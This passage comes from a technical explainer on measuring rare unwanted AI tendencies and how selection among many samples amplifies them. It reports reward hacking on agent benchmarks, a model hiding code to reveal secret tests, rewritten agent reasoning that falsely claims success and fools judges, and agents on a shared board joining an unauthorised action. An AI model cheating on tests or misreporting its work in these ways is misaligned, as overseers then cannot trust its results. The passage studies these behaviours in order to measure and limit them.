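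Forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment that was closer to what an engineer would need. The team sampled at least 100 full answers to each question and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error for the worst question was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 1.5.

The line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual query in the test can tilt it. The forecast also assumes that real queries resemble the test queries. The largest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues checked was about three orders of magnitude. They tested dangerous questions and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. It remains to be shown whether rates of cheating on coding tasks fall on a similar line.

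### Sampling from a copy that misbehaves more often

The forecast requires a rate for every test query, and estimating a rate of 0.01% by counting takes tens of thousands of calls per query. *Importance sampling* reduces this number by drawing samples from a different source, in which the rare event is common, and then correcting for the change of source.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than commercial ones. The models always wrote the most likely next token, so the randomness came from the inputs. Each method had to estimate how often a random input would make a model write a particular token, with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about four billion inputs to find the true rates, but gave each method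 only about 65,000 runs.

One group of methods, importance sampling, searched for inputs that made the token more likely, then weighted the results to correct for that search. A second approach recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, without searching for examples of the token. It split each record into two statistically uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 records into about four billion artificial ones, some of which would produce the rare token. Both approaches were more accurate than ordinary counting, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton thought the second approach could still be useful when examples of the behaviour are too hard to find.

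In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to the full answers of larger open models. They record a model's internal activations on harmful and on safe examples and subtract one average from the other. Adding the resulting vector to the activations while the model writes produces a *steered* copy, which gives harmful answers more often. They then draw $k$ answers $x_i$ from the copy and compute

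$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{model}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{copy}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the detector flags the answer and 0 otherwise. If 100 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and the copy was 2,000 times likelier than the original to write each of them, the estimate is 0.2/2,000, or 0.01%. Drawing 500 answers from the original model would most likely have produced no harmful ones at all.

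Estimates are erratic when the copy differs too much from the original, because a few answers then carry very large weights. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or switch from the copy to the original after the first few tokens. They choose how strongly to steer and when to switch with an automatic search on a tenth of the queries. On 313 harmful requests and five models, 1,000 weighted samples gave estimates that generally matched the rates from 10,000 ordinary ones. Across all their tests, including tests for flattery and invented facts, weighting reduced the number of samples needed 10- to 20-fold.

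Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways that kept its meaning, and the harm rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the rate went from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rewording. The rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave with real users.

The method needs the model's weights, so an engineer who rents a model through an API can't use it. The detector's mistakes also affect the estimate, which converges with enough samples on the rate at which the detector would flag the original model's answers, including false alarms. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that do not write out their reasoning first. Long agent runs would be harder, because the weight is a product over every token and varies more as outputs get longer.

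### Floors that hold with certainty

The limits in the earlier sections hold with 95% confidence, but Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower limit that is certain if the detector is right. They treat a model's possible answers to a prompt as a tree that branches at each token. The probability of a partial answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path. If a partial answer is already harmful, every continuation is too, so the whole branch counts. The total probability of the harmful branches found so far can never exceed the true rate, so any search strategy gives a valid lower limit, and a better strategy gives a higher one. Their search uses a direction in the model's activations, similar to the steering vector, to decide which branch to extend next.

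In one experiment with a small Llama model, the search proved that the rate of harmful answers was at least 0.00004%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, computed from the same number of generated tokens, ran from zero to 5.2%. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.00004% to 5.2%, a range of about five orders of magnitude.

This method can show that a tendency exists when sampling finds none, but it does not lower the upper bound on the tendency's rate, which matters more to someone limiting amplification. It also assumes that an output that begins badly can never turn out good. This is true when checking for banned words but not always for code, since a program might begin with a table of stored answers and then solve the problem properly.

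### Base rates in agent benchmarks

Some tendencies are common enough to count directly. In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), AI agents build models that predict one column of a data table from the others. Each of the three tasks contains a shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but fails on a hidden one. In the first, the same sources of data appear in the training and public test sets, so an agent can look up a source's usual value instead of predicting it. In the second, the training set contains near-copies of the public test rows. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so the honest result is 50% accuracy, and an agent can beat it only by fitting the public answers.

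Seven agents hacked in 57.1% of runs on average, ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate was 82.5% on the first task, 72.5% on the second and 16.3% on the third. The rate also fell from 71% with 100 rows of data to 48% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data makes the honest signal easier to find. On the first task, where looking up the answer remained the easiest option, extra data did not lower the rate in the same way.

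A warning in the prompt against such shortcuts reduced the average from 60% to 54%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the change, dropping from 62% to 38%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked slightly more often with the warning.

Two language-model judges decided which runs were hacks, and they agreed on 93.6% of them. Their disagreement on the other 6.4% hardly affects the result at these rates, but it would far exceed the base rate of a tendency that appears in 0.1% of calls.

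*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to detect hacks. Agents play text games such as Wordle with access to a file system that contains planted temptations, including a solution file and a bug in the game code. The program records when an agent opens the file or exploits the bug, although an agent might open the file out of curiosity. Averaged over 12 models, the hack rate was 13% for the solution file and 35% for the bug. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but used the bug 28% of the time. Its 0% comes from at most 65 sessions, so by the rule of three its true rate could be about 4.5%.

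Hacking rates generally rose as the games became harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Explicitly banning hacking lowered the rates, but not to zero. Telling the models that they would be replaced if they lost had little effect, though the Claude and Gemini models hacked less when told this.

*SpecBench* instead reports the gap between the share of visible tests that a program passes and the share of hidden tests it passes. For the worst tenth of runs, this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up the test inputs. The gap can't be read as a base rate, because an average gap of 20 points could mean that every run fails a fifth of the hidden tests or that one run in five fails all of them. It also includes honest attempts that pass tests of single features but fail tests that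 combine them, because their parts do not work together.

These percentages describe whole runs, in which an agent revises its work many times and checks the score as it goes, so some selection has already happened inside each run. They are suitable base rates for a system that picks among finished runs, but not for one that picks among first drafts. Failed runs can also make a tendency look rarer. Kimi K2.5 logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs and hacked in 46.8% of the rest. A system that keeps the best-scoring run would discard most of the empty runs, so 46.8% is the better starting point for predicting its output.

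### When samples depend on each other

The rule of three assumes that samples are independent. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of earlier games. Models often played several games before finding the solution file, and once a model had used the file, it almost always did so again. Testing the same models on single fresh games would therefore understate how often they cheat in a long session.

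Repetition of this kind also makes a clean test weaker than it looks. Suppose 20 sessions of ten games contain no hacks. Treating them as 200 independent games would put the rate below 1.5%. If the games within a session nearly always go the same way, the engineer has only 20 samples, and up to 14% of sessions might involve cheating. In between, a formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of samples as

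$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of games per session and $\rho$ is the correlation between games in the same session. With 200 games, ten per session and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is about 24.

Agents that read each other's work are not independent samples either. In the multi-agent coding experiments described above, models received passing programs as examples from other models that had learned to hack in training. With ten examples from the more influential of two such models, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 85% of its programs and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it received the error messages, it went on to hack in 25% of cases, which a test of first attempts alone would have missed.

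Whether a hack spreads depends on how often agents copy it and how often they succeed honestly. Suppose each agent sees $k$ passing programs from the previous round. Let $\theta$ be the probability that it hacks when exactly one of them is a hack, and $u$ the probability that its program passes when none of them is. While hacks are still rare, their share of the passing programs changes in each round by a factor of

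$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{k\theta}{u}$$

With five examples and a 4% chance of copying, the factor is 0.4 if agents pass half the time, and the hack dies out. On a hard task where they pass 10% of the time, the factor is 2, and the hack's share doubles each round at first. The factor is higher on hard tasks because fewer honest passes dilute the hacks, as with filters. The formula assumes that agents never hack without an example, so it describes how a hack spreads but not how it starts.

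METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many agents sharing a message board had joined an unauthorised action. So a thousand agents on one board may amount to a single sample. To apply the rule of three, the engineer has to run many separate groups and count each group once.

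## Measuring whether the evaluator favours the tendency

An engineer needs both the base rate and the selection ratio to predict how often a system will return outputs that show a tendency. Measuring the ratio requires a sample of candidates and a check that is more reliable than the evaluator.

### Estimating the ratio from labelled candidates

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw candidates from the model with the prompt and settings of the real system.
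2. Label each candidate as showing the tendency or not, using the stronger check. This could be a larger hidden set of tests or a person who reads the code.
3. Run the evaluator on every candidate and compute its acceptance rate in each group.
4. Divide the two rates and put an interval around the result.

The label must not depend on the evaluator's verdict. In the earlier examples, a solution counted as fake only if it passed the visible tests. For this measurement, the engineer needs a definition that doesn't mention the tests, such as "returns stored answers". Some programs that return stored answers fail the visible tests, for example because the model copied an answer wrongly.

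Suppose that 20 of 1,000 attempts at a task return stored answers and 18 of these pass, while 49 of the other 980 pass. The acceptance rates are 90% and 5%, so the selection ratio is 18. If the evaluator accepts $x$ of $m$ candidates with the tendency and $y$ of $n$ without it, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\frac{x/m}{y/n}\times\exp\left(\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac1x-\frac1m+\frac1y-\frac1n}\right)$$

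Here it runs from about 13 to 25. The engineer could also have counted the fake programs directly, which made up 18 of the 67 accepted programs, or 27%. But the ratio can carry over to a different base rate. If a new prompt halves the rate of stored answers to 1%, and the programs are otherwise similar, a ratio of 18 implies that about 15% of accepted programs will be fake.

The interval is unreliable when the evaluator accepts only a few candidates in either group. On a very hard task, it may accept no honest ones. By the rule of three, if 300 honest attempts all fail, the honest pass rate could still be as high as 1%. If 90% of fakes pass, the selection ratio is then at least about 90, and the data give no upper limit.

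Labelling errors usually make the evaluator look less biased than it is. Suppose that 1% of outputs are fake and that the tests accept every fake and 5% of everything else, so the true ratio of acceptance rates is 20. The detector from the last section catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of other outputs, so most of the outputs it flags are not fake. The tests therefore accept only 35% of flagged outputs, and the measured ratio is about 7. Reading the flagged programs and removing the false alarms brings the estimate back to nearly 20.

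### A separate ratio for each task

In the filter example, the same tests had a selection ratio of 2 on an easy task and 100 on a hard one. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. If we pool all the attempts, honest attempts pass 25.5% of the time and the ratio is 3.9. Applying that ratio to every task gives an estimate that 3.8% of accepted solutions are fake, when the true figures are 2% on the easy tasks and 50% on the hard ones.

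An engineer can rarely estimate both acceptance rates for every task, because 32 attempts at one task will usually include no fakes. The rate for honest attempts varies more between tasks and is easier to measure, since nearly all attempts are honest. The engineer can therefore estimate that rate for each task and use a single acceptance rate for fakes across similar tasks. This fails if the tests are much easier to fool on some tasks than on others, which the engineer can check by prompting the model to cheat on a few tasks of each kind.

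Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows how much pooling acceptance rates across tasks can distort a forecast. The study uses a labelled pilot, typically 8 to 64 samples per task with the evaluator's verdicts, to predict how often a system will submit a right answer on new tasks. One test used eight language models as judges on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the system drew 64 candidates, taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised success by 4.8 percentage points. The pooled forecast predicted a gain of 10 points, while a forecast that kept each pilot task's own rates predicted 4.6. The pooled forecast was too high because the judges' acceptance rates, for both right and wrong answers, varied with the difficulty of the question.

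### Evaluators that give scores

Best-of-N ranks candidates, so a pair of acceptance rates is not enough to describe its evaluator. The engineer can instead sort the labelled candidates into bins by score. Let $R_b$ be the fraction of all candidates that fall in bin $b$ or a lower one, and $t_b$ the tendency's share of the candidates in bin $b$. A result that Iyengar proves for right answers gives the tendency's rate among selected outputs as

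$$p_N=\sum_b\left(R_b^N-R_{b-1}^N\right)t_b$$

The bracket is the probability that the best candidate falls in bin $b$. If the top 1% of candidates by score contains 20% fakes, best-of-300 returns a fake at least 19% of the time, however rare fakes are elsewhere. As the number of candidates grows, the rate approaches the tendency's share of the top bin, so most of the labelling should go there. Assuming a shape for the tail is risky. When Iyengar replaced the measured tail of scores with a normal curve in a test on software repairs, the forecast went from 5 points too high to 7 points too low.

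The correlation between an evaluator's scores and true quality is a poor guide to how good its top-scored candidates are. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compared language-model judges of code with the results of running it. The linear correlation was only about 0.12, yet picking the program the judge scored highest out of 32 achieved 74% of what picking by execution results did. In a synthetic test, a simpler scorer with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% with 4,096 candidates. Estimates based on the ranks of the scores worked much better for the real judges, with a median error of 4%.

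### Wrong answers that pass the tests

Wrong answers are the easiest tendency to label because a more thorough set of tests can serve as the stronger check. Stroebl and colleagues did this with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two benchmarks that add many tests to older sets of short Python problems. For each model they used at least 200 solutions per problem on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

They found that weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. This limits how accurate a weak model can become through repeated attempts. Suppose a strong model solves 85% of problems in one call, while only 80% of a weak model's accepted solutions are right. More attempts cannot bring the weak model up to 85%, because 20% of the solutions it gets accepted will still be wrong. On HumanEval+, several models could not match a single call to GPT-4o for this reason, even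 with unlimited attempts.

Benchmark problems with poor tests caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ problems, more than 10% of the accepted solutions were wrong, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on these problems. The extended tests also had errors. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP+ problems on which every solution from every model that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mainly because the extended tests mishandled large numbers.

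These false acceptances were mostly ordinary bugs. In one, a function that should return the positive numbers in a list also rounded them down to integers, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers. The evidence therefore concerns mistakes, and a deliberate attempt to pass the tests could succeed more often.

Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval show how the ceiling arises. Stroebl and colleagues call a problem easy if the model solves it at least half the time.

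| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the benchmark | 58% | 42% |
| Attempts that are wrong | 13% | 87% |
| Wrong attempts that pass the tests | 25% | 25% |
| Accepted solutions that are wrong | 3.6% | 63% |

The tests accept all right solutions and a quarter of wrong ones, so the selection ratio for wrong answers is 0.25. The evaluator reduces the share of wrong solutions on both easy and hard problems, but most accepted solutions to hard problems are still wrong because the model gets so many hard problems wrong.

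By these figures, a system that makes one attempt per problem answers 56% of problems correctly and 11% wrongly, and leaves the rest unanswered. With unlimited attempts it always answers, and is right on 72% and wrong on 28%. The extra attempts add 16 points of right answers and 17 points of wrong ones. The best number of attempts is two if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and zero if it does ten times as much harm.

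Stroebl and colleagues also measured this directly. They drew 200 solutions per problem, shuffled their order 1,000 times, and gave the system a reward of 1 for each right answer and a penalty for each wrong one. The best number of attempts was often below 10, and with a penalty of 4 it was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. With extra attempts, wrong answers became much more common for Llama 3.1 70B but increased only slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, for which the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty was small. The researchers could not explain the difference.

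### Whether stronger models fool tests more often

Iyengar reports a seemingly opposite result on the same HumanEval+ data, where wrong answers from stronger models were more likely to pass the original tests. The rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with accuracy across 17 models was 0.97. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two results have different denominators. Iyengar's figure is the share of wrong answers that pass, whereas the accuracy ceiling depends on the share of passing answers that are wrong.

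The share of errors that pass can rise while the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls, as reported. Suppose all correct answers pass. A weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its errors pass, while a strong model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its errors pass. About 12% of the weak model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. The strong model's accepted answers are better overall because it makes far fewer errors, although each error is about 20 times more likely to pass.

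The comparison changes on problems that both models rarely solve. If each is right 1% of the time and the same pass rates apply, 60% of the weak model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 97% of the strong model's. Upgrading the model in a system that retries until an answer passes may therefore improve average results but worsen results on the hardest tasks. A selection ratio measured with the old model does not apply to the new one.

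Adjusting the threshold can remove much of the effect for evaluators that give a score, but unit tests have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar used 19 reward models to compare wrong answers that Llama 3.1 70B and 8B gave to maths problems. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's errors passed more often with 16 of the 19. Setting the threshold separately for each Llama model, so that 90% of its right answers passed, reduced this to 9. The reward models had been giving the larger model higher scores for right and wrong answers alike. An engineer who looked only at the acceptance rate for wrong answers would have blamed the evaluator for a preference that the ratio mostly cancels out.

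### Judges that make the same mistakes

Asking several judges and taking the majority lowers the share of wrong answers only if it lowers the selection ratio for them. Iyengar gives a simple case in which majority voting raises both. Suppose 60% of wrong answers are convincing, and a judge accepts these 75% of the time and the other wrong answers 5% of the time. A single judge then accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a very large panel accepts nearly all of the convincing ones and none of the others, or about 60% in total. Suppose also that all judges accept the same 90% of right answers and reject the rest, so the panel accepts 90% too. If 40% of candidates are right, replacing the single judge with the panel lowers the share of right answers among those accepted from 56% to 50%.

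The same thing happened, less dramatically, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. The accepted answers became slightly worse on 61% of the problems, but the whole system's success rate changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points. On GPQA, by contrast, the extra verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved the accepted answers on 86% of questions. The engineer can find out which case applies by running the panel on the labelled sample and recomputing the ratio.

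### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefit of an evaluator by *verifier gain*, the share of right answers among those the verifier accepts minus the share among all the solver's answers. If a solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, 73% of accepted answers are right and the gain is 13 points. If the verifier instead accepts 80% of wrong answers, the gain falls to 3 points. The gain is zero when the selection ratio for wrong answers is 1, and negative when the verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

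To test the measure, Lu and colleagues paired 12 solvers with 12 verifiers and let each solver try up to ten times until the verifier accepted an answer. The predicted gain correlated with the real one, and more strongly at ten attempts than at three. This supports using verifier gain to rank pairs, but not necessarily to predict the size of the improvement. In the Llama 3.1 8B results above, for example, 84% of all accepted solutions are right, a gain of 28 points over the single-call accuracy of 56%. With unlimited attempts, accuracy rises by only 16 points, because the system eventually answers the hard problems as often as the easy ones.

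Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that verifiers helped least when judging their own answers and most when judging answers from a different model family. As models became better solvers, they also became more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. The researchers measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting the texts into vectors and comparing their directions. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Among the 108 pairs from different families, the gain from verification fell clearly as similarity rose.

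Resemblance may not fully explain the weak results of self-checking. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their own work, but 96% and 73% of their solutions already included phrases such as "let me check", compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Another check of the same kind may therefore have caught few additional errors. Gains were also larger in maths, Sudoku and logic puzzles than in tests of factual knowledge, where checking an answer takes about the same knowledge as producing it.

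In the coding example, this suggests that a model judging its own fake solutions may accept them more often than another company's model would. Lu and colleagues measured wrong answers rather than cheating, so the engineer would still have to test this on labelled fakes.

### Answers that persuade the judge

Many judges read the candidate's explanation as well as its answer, which can lead them to accept more wrong answers. An experimenter can measure this effect by showing a judge the same answer twice and changing only the explanation. Any difference between the verdicts then comes from the explanation or from random variation in the judge.

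*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) used this design with 14 judges. Adding a plausible explanation lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points on average, and an explanation written to persuade lowered it by about the same amount, 12.5 points. The decline averaged 20 points for open models and ranged from 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial models. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected wrong answers more often when they came with an explanation.

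The experiment also included an empty explanation, which gave no support for the answer, to show how often verdicts change without any persuasion. When the explanation was empty, a judge accepted 10% of the wrong answers it had previously called "definitely incorrect", compared with 36–39% when the explanation was plausible. Without this control, the experimenter would have attributed the whole 36–39% to persuasion.

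*Gaming the Judge* (2026) applied the idea to web agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a hotel. Nine judges read records of 800 attempts, with the screenshots, actions and written reasoning from each. The experimenters rewrote only the reasoning. In one example, the agent selected the wrong check-in date, but the rewritten reasoning claimed it had selected the right one. The judge changed its verdict from failure to success, although the screenshots still showed the error.

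False claims of progress raised the acceptance of failed attempts by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, and changes in tone alone raised it by 5 to 10 points. Judges with similar accuracy on the original records differed widely in how much the rewriting affected them, so that accuracy does not show which judge is safer. Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it.

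The size of the effect also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Acceptance of failed attempts rose by similar amounts for the two judges, 7.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for o4-mini. But this was an increase of 50% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 117% for o4-mini, because o4-mini had accepted only about 6% of failures to begin with, against about 16% for Claude Sonnet 4. Failed attempts with misleading reasoning are therefore 1.5 times as likely as other failed attempts to pass Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.2 times as likely to pass o4-mini. These ratios determine how far selection concentrates misleading reasoning among the failures that pass. The more accurate judge, o4-mini, accepts fewer failures, but a larger share of those it accepts will be misleading.

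In a different setting, Reddy M and Karmakar prompted a model to write code that would impress a language-model judge, and this did not raise the judge's scores. But when they searched through honest attempts for the ones the judge had overrated most, they found gaps of 0.53 between its scores and the results of running the code. An evaluator's resistance to deliberate persuasion is therefore weak evidence that it will score accurately when a system picks the highest-scoring of many honest candidates.

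Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, raises the same concern about training methods that reward a model according to its own verdicts on answers, with no known solution for comparison. Zhou argues that such a verdict does not track correctness once the judge has seen a candidate answer. The labelled-sample procedure can test this before training begins. It can also show whether a preference model scores flattering answers above frank ones.

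### How the scoring of cheating can decide the result

The labels sometimes matter more than anything else in the measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In some cases it hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

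| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Every row uses the same attempts, but the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not regard any of the three figures as robust. One reason is that few of the test tasks are long. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 would take a person 16 hours or more. Prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats, so even the 11.3-hour estimate partly depends on METR's instructions.

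A system that selected on the same scores without detecting cheating would accept these attempts as successes, and its operator would see something like the bottom row. Excluding them also distorts the results, because it removes a task's failures along with its cheating. It left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. An engineer cannot calculate a selection ratio for such a task, because there are no honest attempts to compare with the cheating ones. More sampling might produce some, but until it does, the engineer should record the ratio as unknown. Filling the gap with the average from easier tasks would make the evaluator look safe on the tasks where the model cheats most.

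## Testing the whole system as the number of samples grows

An engineer can use a tendency's base rate and selection ratio to forecast how often a system will return outputs that show it. To check the forecast, the engineer can measure the tendency's rate among selected outputs at several values of N, the number of samples, and compare it with the rate among all candidates. Several values are needed because the rate among selected outputs can rise, fall or change direction as N grows.

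### Reusing one pool of candidates

Running the system separately at each N wastes most of the sampling. A cheaper test draws one pool and uses it for every N:

1. Draw a pool of candidates for a task, say 64, and save them all with their proxy scores.
2. Label each candidate with the stronger check, as for the selection ratio.
3. Calculate how often best-of-N would return a candidate with the tendency if it drew a random group of 1, 4, 16 or 64 from the pool.
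4. Repeat for many tasks and average the results.

The third step needs no random draws. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives a formula for it, taken from *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a model that answers questions by browsing the web. Sort the $S$ candidates in the pool from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and let $h_i$ be 1 if the candidate in place $i$ shows the tendency and 0 otherwise. The rate among selected outputs is

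$$\hat p_N=\sum_{i=N}^{S}\frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{S}{N}}\,h_i$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $N$ in which candidate $i$ has the top score. For that to happen, the other $N-1$ members must come from the $i-1$ candidates ranked below it. At $N=1$ the formula gives the tendency's rate in the pool, so dividing $\hat p_N$ by $\hat p_1$ gives the amplification factor.

Suppose a pool of 64 programs contains one fake solution. The table shows how often best-of-N would return it, depending on where the evaluator ranks it.

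| Rank of the fake | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.6% | 6.3% | 25% | 100% |
| Second | 1.6% | 6.0% | 19% | 0% |
| Tenth | 1.6% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 0% |

At $N=64$ the whole pool forms a single group, so each task gives only a yes or a no, and a small change in one score can switch the answer. A pool several times larger than the largest $N$ gives steadier results and needs little extra labelling, because high-ranked candidates carry nearly all the weight. With 640 candidates and $N=64$, the top 60 carry over 99% of it. The engineer can label those 60 and a random sample of the rest, which is enough to estimate a base rate unless the tendency is very rare.

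The formula assumes that no two scores are equal. If the real system breaks ties at random, the tied candidates should share their combined weight equally. Candidates for the same task resemble each other, so a confidence interval should come from resampling whole tasks rather than single candidates.

As a stronger check, *WebGPT* used a second reward model, trained on separate data, to predict how people would rate the selected answers. The predictions were good up to $N=64$, but according to the paper they will probably become too optimistic at large $N$, because selection will find answers that the second model also overrates.

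An engineer can also use a saved pool to compare evaluators on the same candidates. *Verification Trap* (2026) did this with 64 candidate programs per task, on coding tasks whose descriptions contained a false premise. A language model wrote the tests that ranked the programs. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 reduced the rate of avoidable wrong choices only slightly, by at most 0.4 points on HumanEval+ and about 3 on MBPP. The paper attributes these errors to contaminated tests rather than too few tests. Presumably, a model that accepts a false premise also writes tests based on it.

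This method suits systems that choose among finished outputs. If a system chooses at every turn of an agent's work, each choice affects the next set of candidates. Saved candidates then show what the selector would pick only in the situations that one run reached, so the engineer has to rerun the whole system at each N to see the full effect.

### True quality that rises and then falls

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues reported an early result of this kind in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They trained one language model to solve grade-school maths problems and a second model, the evaluator, to estimate the probability that a solution was right. To train the evaluator, they sampled 100 solutions per problem and labelled each only by its final answer, so some solutions labelled right had reached the correct answer by faulty reasoning.

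With a 6-billion-parameter evaluator, accuracy rose as the system drew up to 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a longer search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". They used 100 solutions in most of their tests, which gave most of the benefit with much less computation. The decline could also have come from the wider spread of scores among wrong answers that Yano and colleagues later described, even if no single solution was adversarial. Plotting accuracy against N cannot distinguish these explanations, so someone would have to read the solutions that scored highest at large N.

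Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall much more precisely. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of this model's comparisons between pairs of answers, and used these smaller models as the evaluators. They then ran best-of-N with up to 60,000 candidates, reusing one pool for every N.

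The proxy score kept climbing with N, while true quality rose and then fell. The gain in true quality over a single draw followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, $\sqrt{\log N-(N-1)/N}$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the evaluator. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that value. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to $N=1{,}000$ and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, so its success there was a real prediction.

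The formula also shows that a small test can miss the decline. Suppose the gain from an evaluator peaks at $d=2$, or about 150 candidates. The system gets 64% of the maximum gain at $N=4$, 90% at 16 and 99% at 64, so an engineer who tested only these values would see steady improvement. The gain falls to 66% of the maximum at 60,000 candidates and would reach zero only at about 24 million. For an evaluator like this one, drawing somewhat too many candidates does little harm.

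Random error in the evaluator would not explain the fall if the proxy score were true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting for the score would then still raise true quality on average. If the noise and true quality had equal variance, half of each gain in score would be real. Gao and colleagues concluded that either their evaluators' noise broke these assumptions or some other effect was at work. Answers with extreme scores may be of an unusual kind that the evaluator misjudges.

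They also compared generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from selection, but true quality peaked at nearly the same divergence for both.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* repeated the experiment with small open models and up to 12,500 candidates per prompt. It found the same pattern, but the decline under best-of-N was hard to see until the experimenters flipped 25% of the labels used to train the reward models. For a question about the closest airport to Seattle, the answer selected by a single reward model named the right airport, then added an irrelevant and garbled claim about direct flights from San Francisco.

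In the same experiments, an evaluator's error on held-out comparisons did not predict how well it would withstand selection. The reward model with the highest error did not over-optimise, while others with lower errors did. A designer choosing between two evaluators therefore needs to run the selection test on both.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the amount of data used to train the evaluator. They saved 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, tested N up to 8,192 and varied the number of training comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gain in true quality grew very slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for their smallest evaluator. In their theoretical model, the number of candidates worth drawing grows much faster, at a rate between $\sqrt M$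 and $M$. More training data can therefore support a much larger N, but it improves quality only modestly. Their peaks are probably slightly too high, because they chose the best N on the same prompts they used to report the gain.

These experiments measured average quality or accuracy, and the unwanted outcome was often common. In the maths study, for example, a 6-billion-parameter model without an evaluator solved only about 21% of problems. The experiments show that an evaluator can stop being useful at large N, but they do not show how much more frequent a specific rare behaviour becomes.

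### A robot whose evaluator makes known errors

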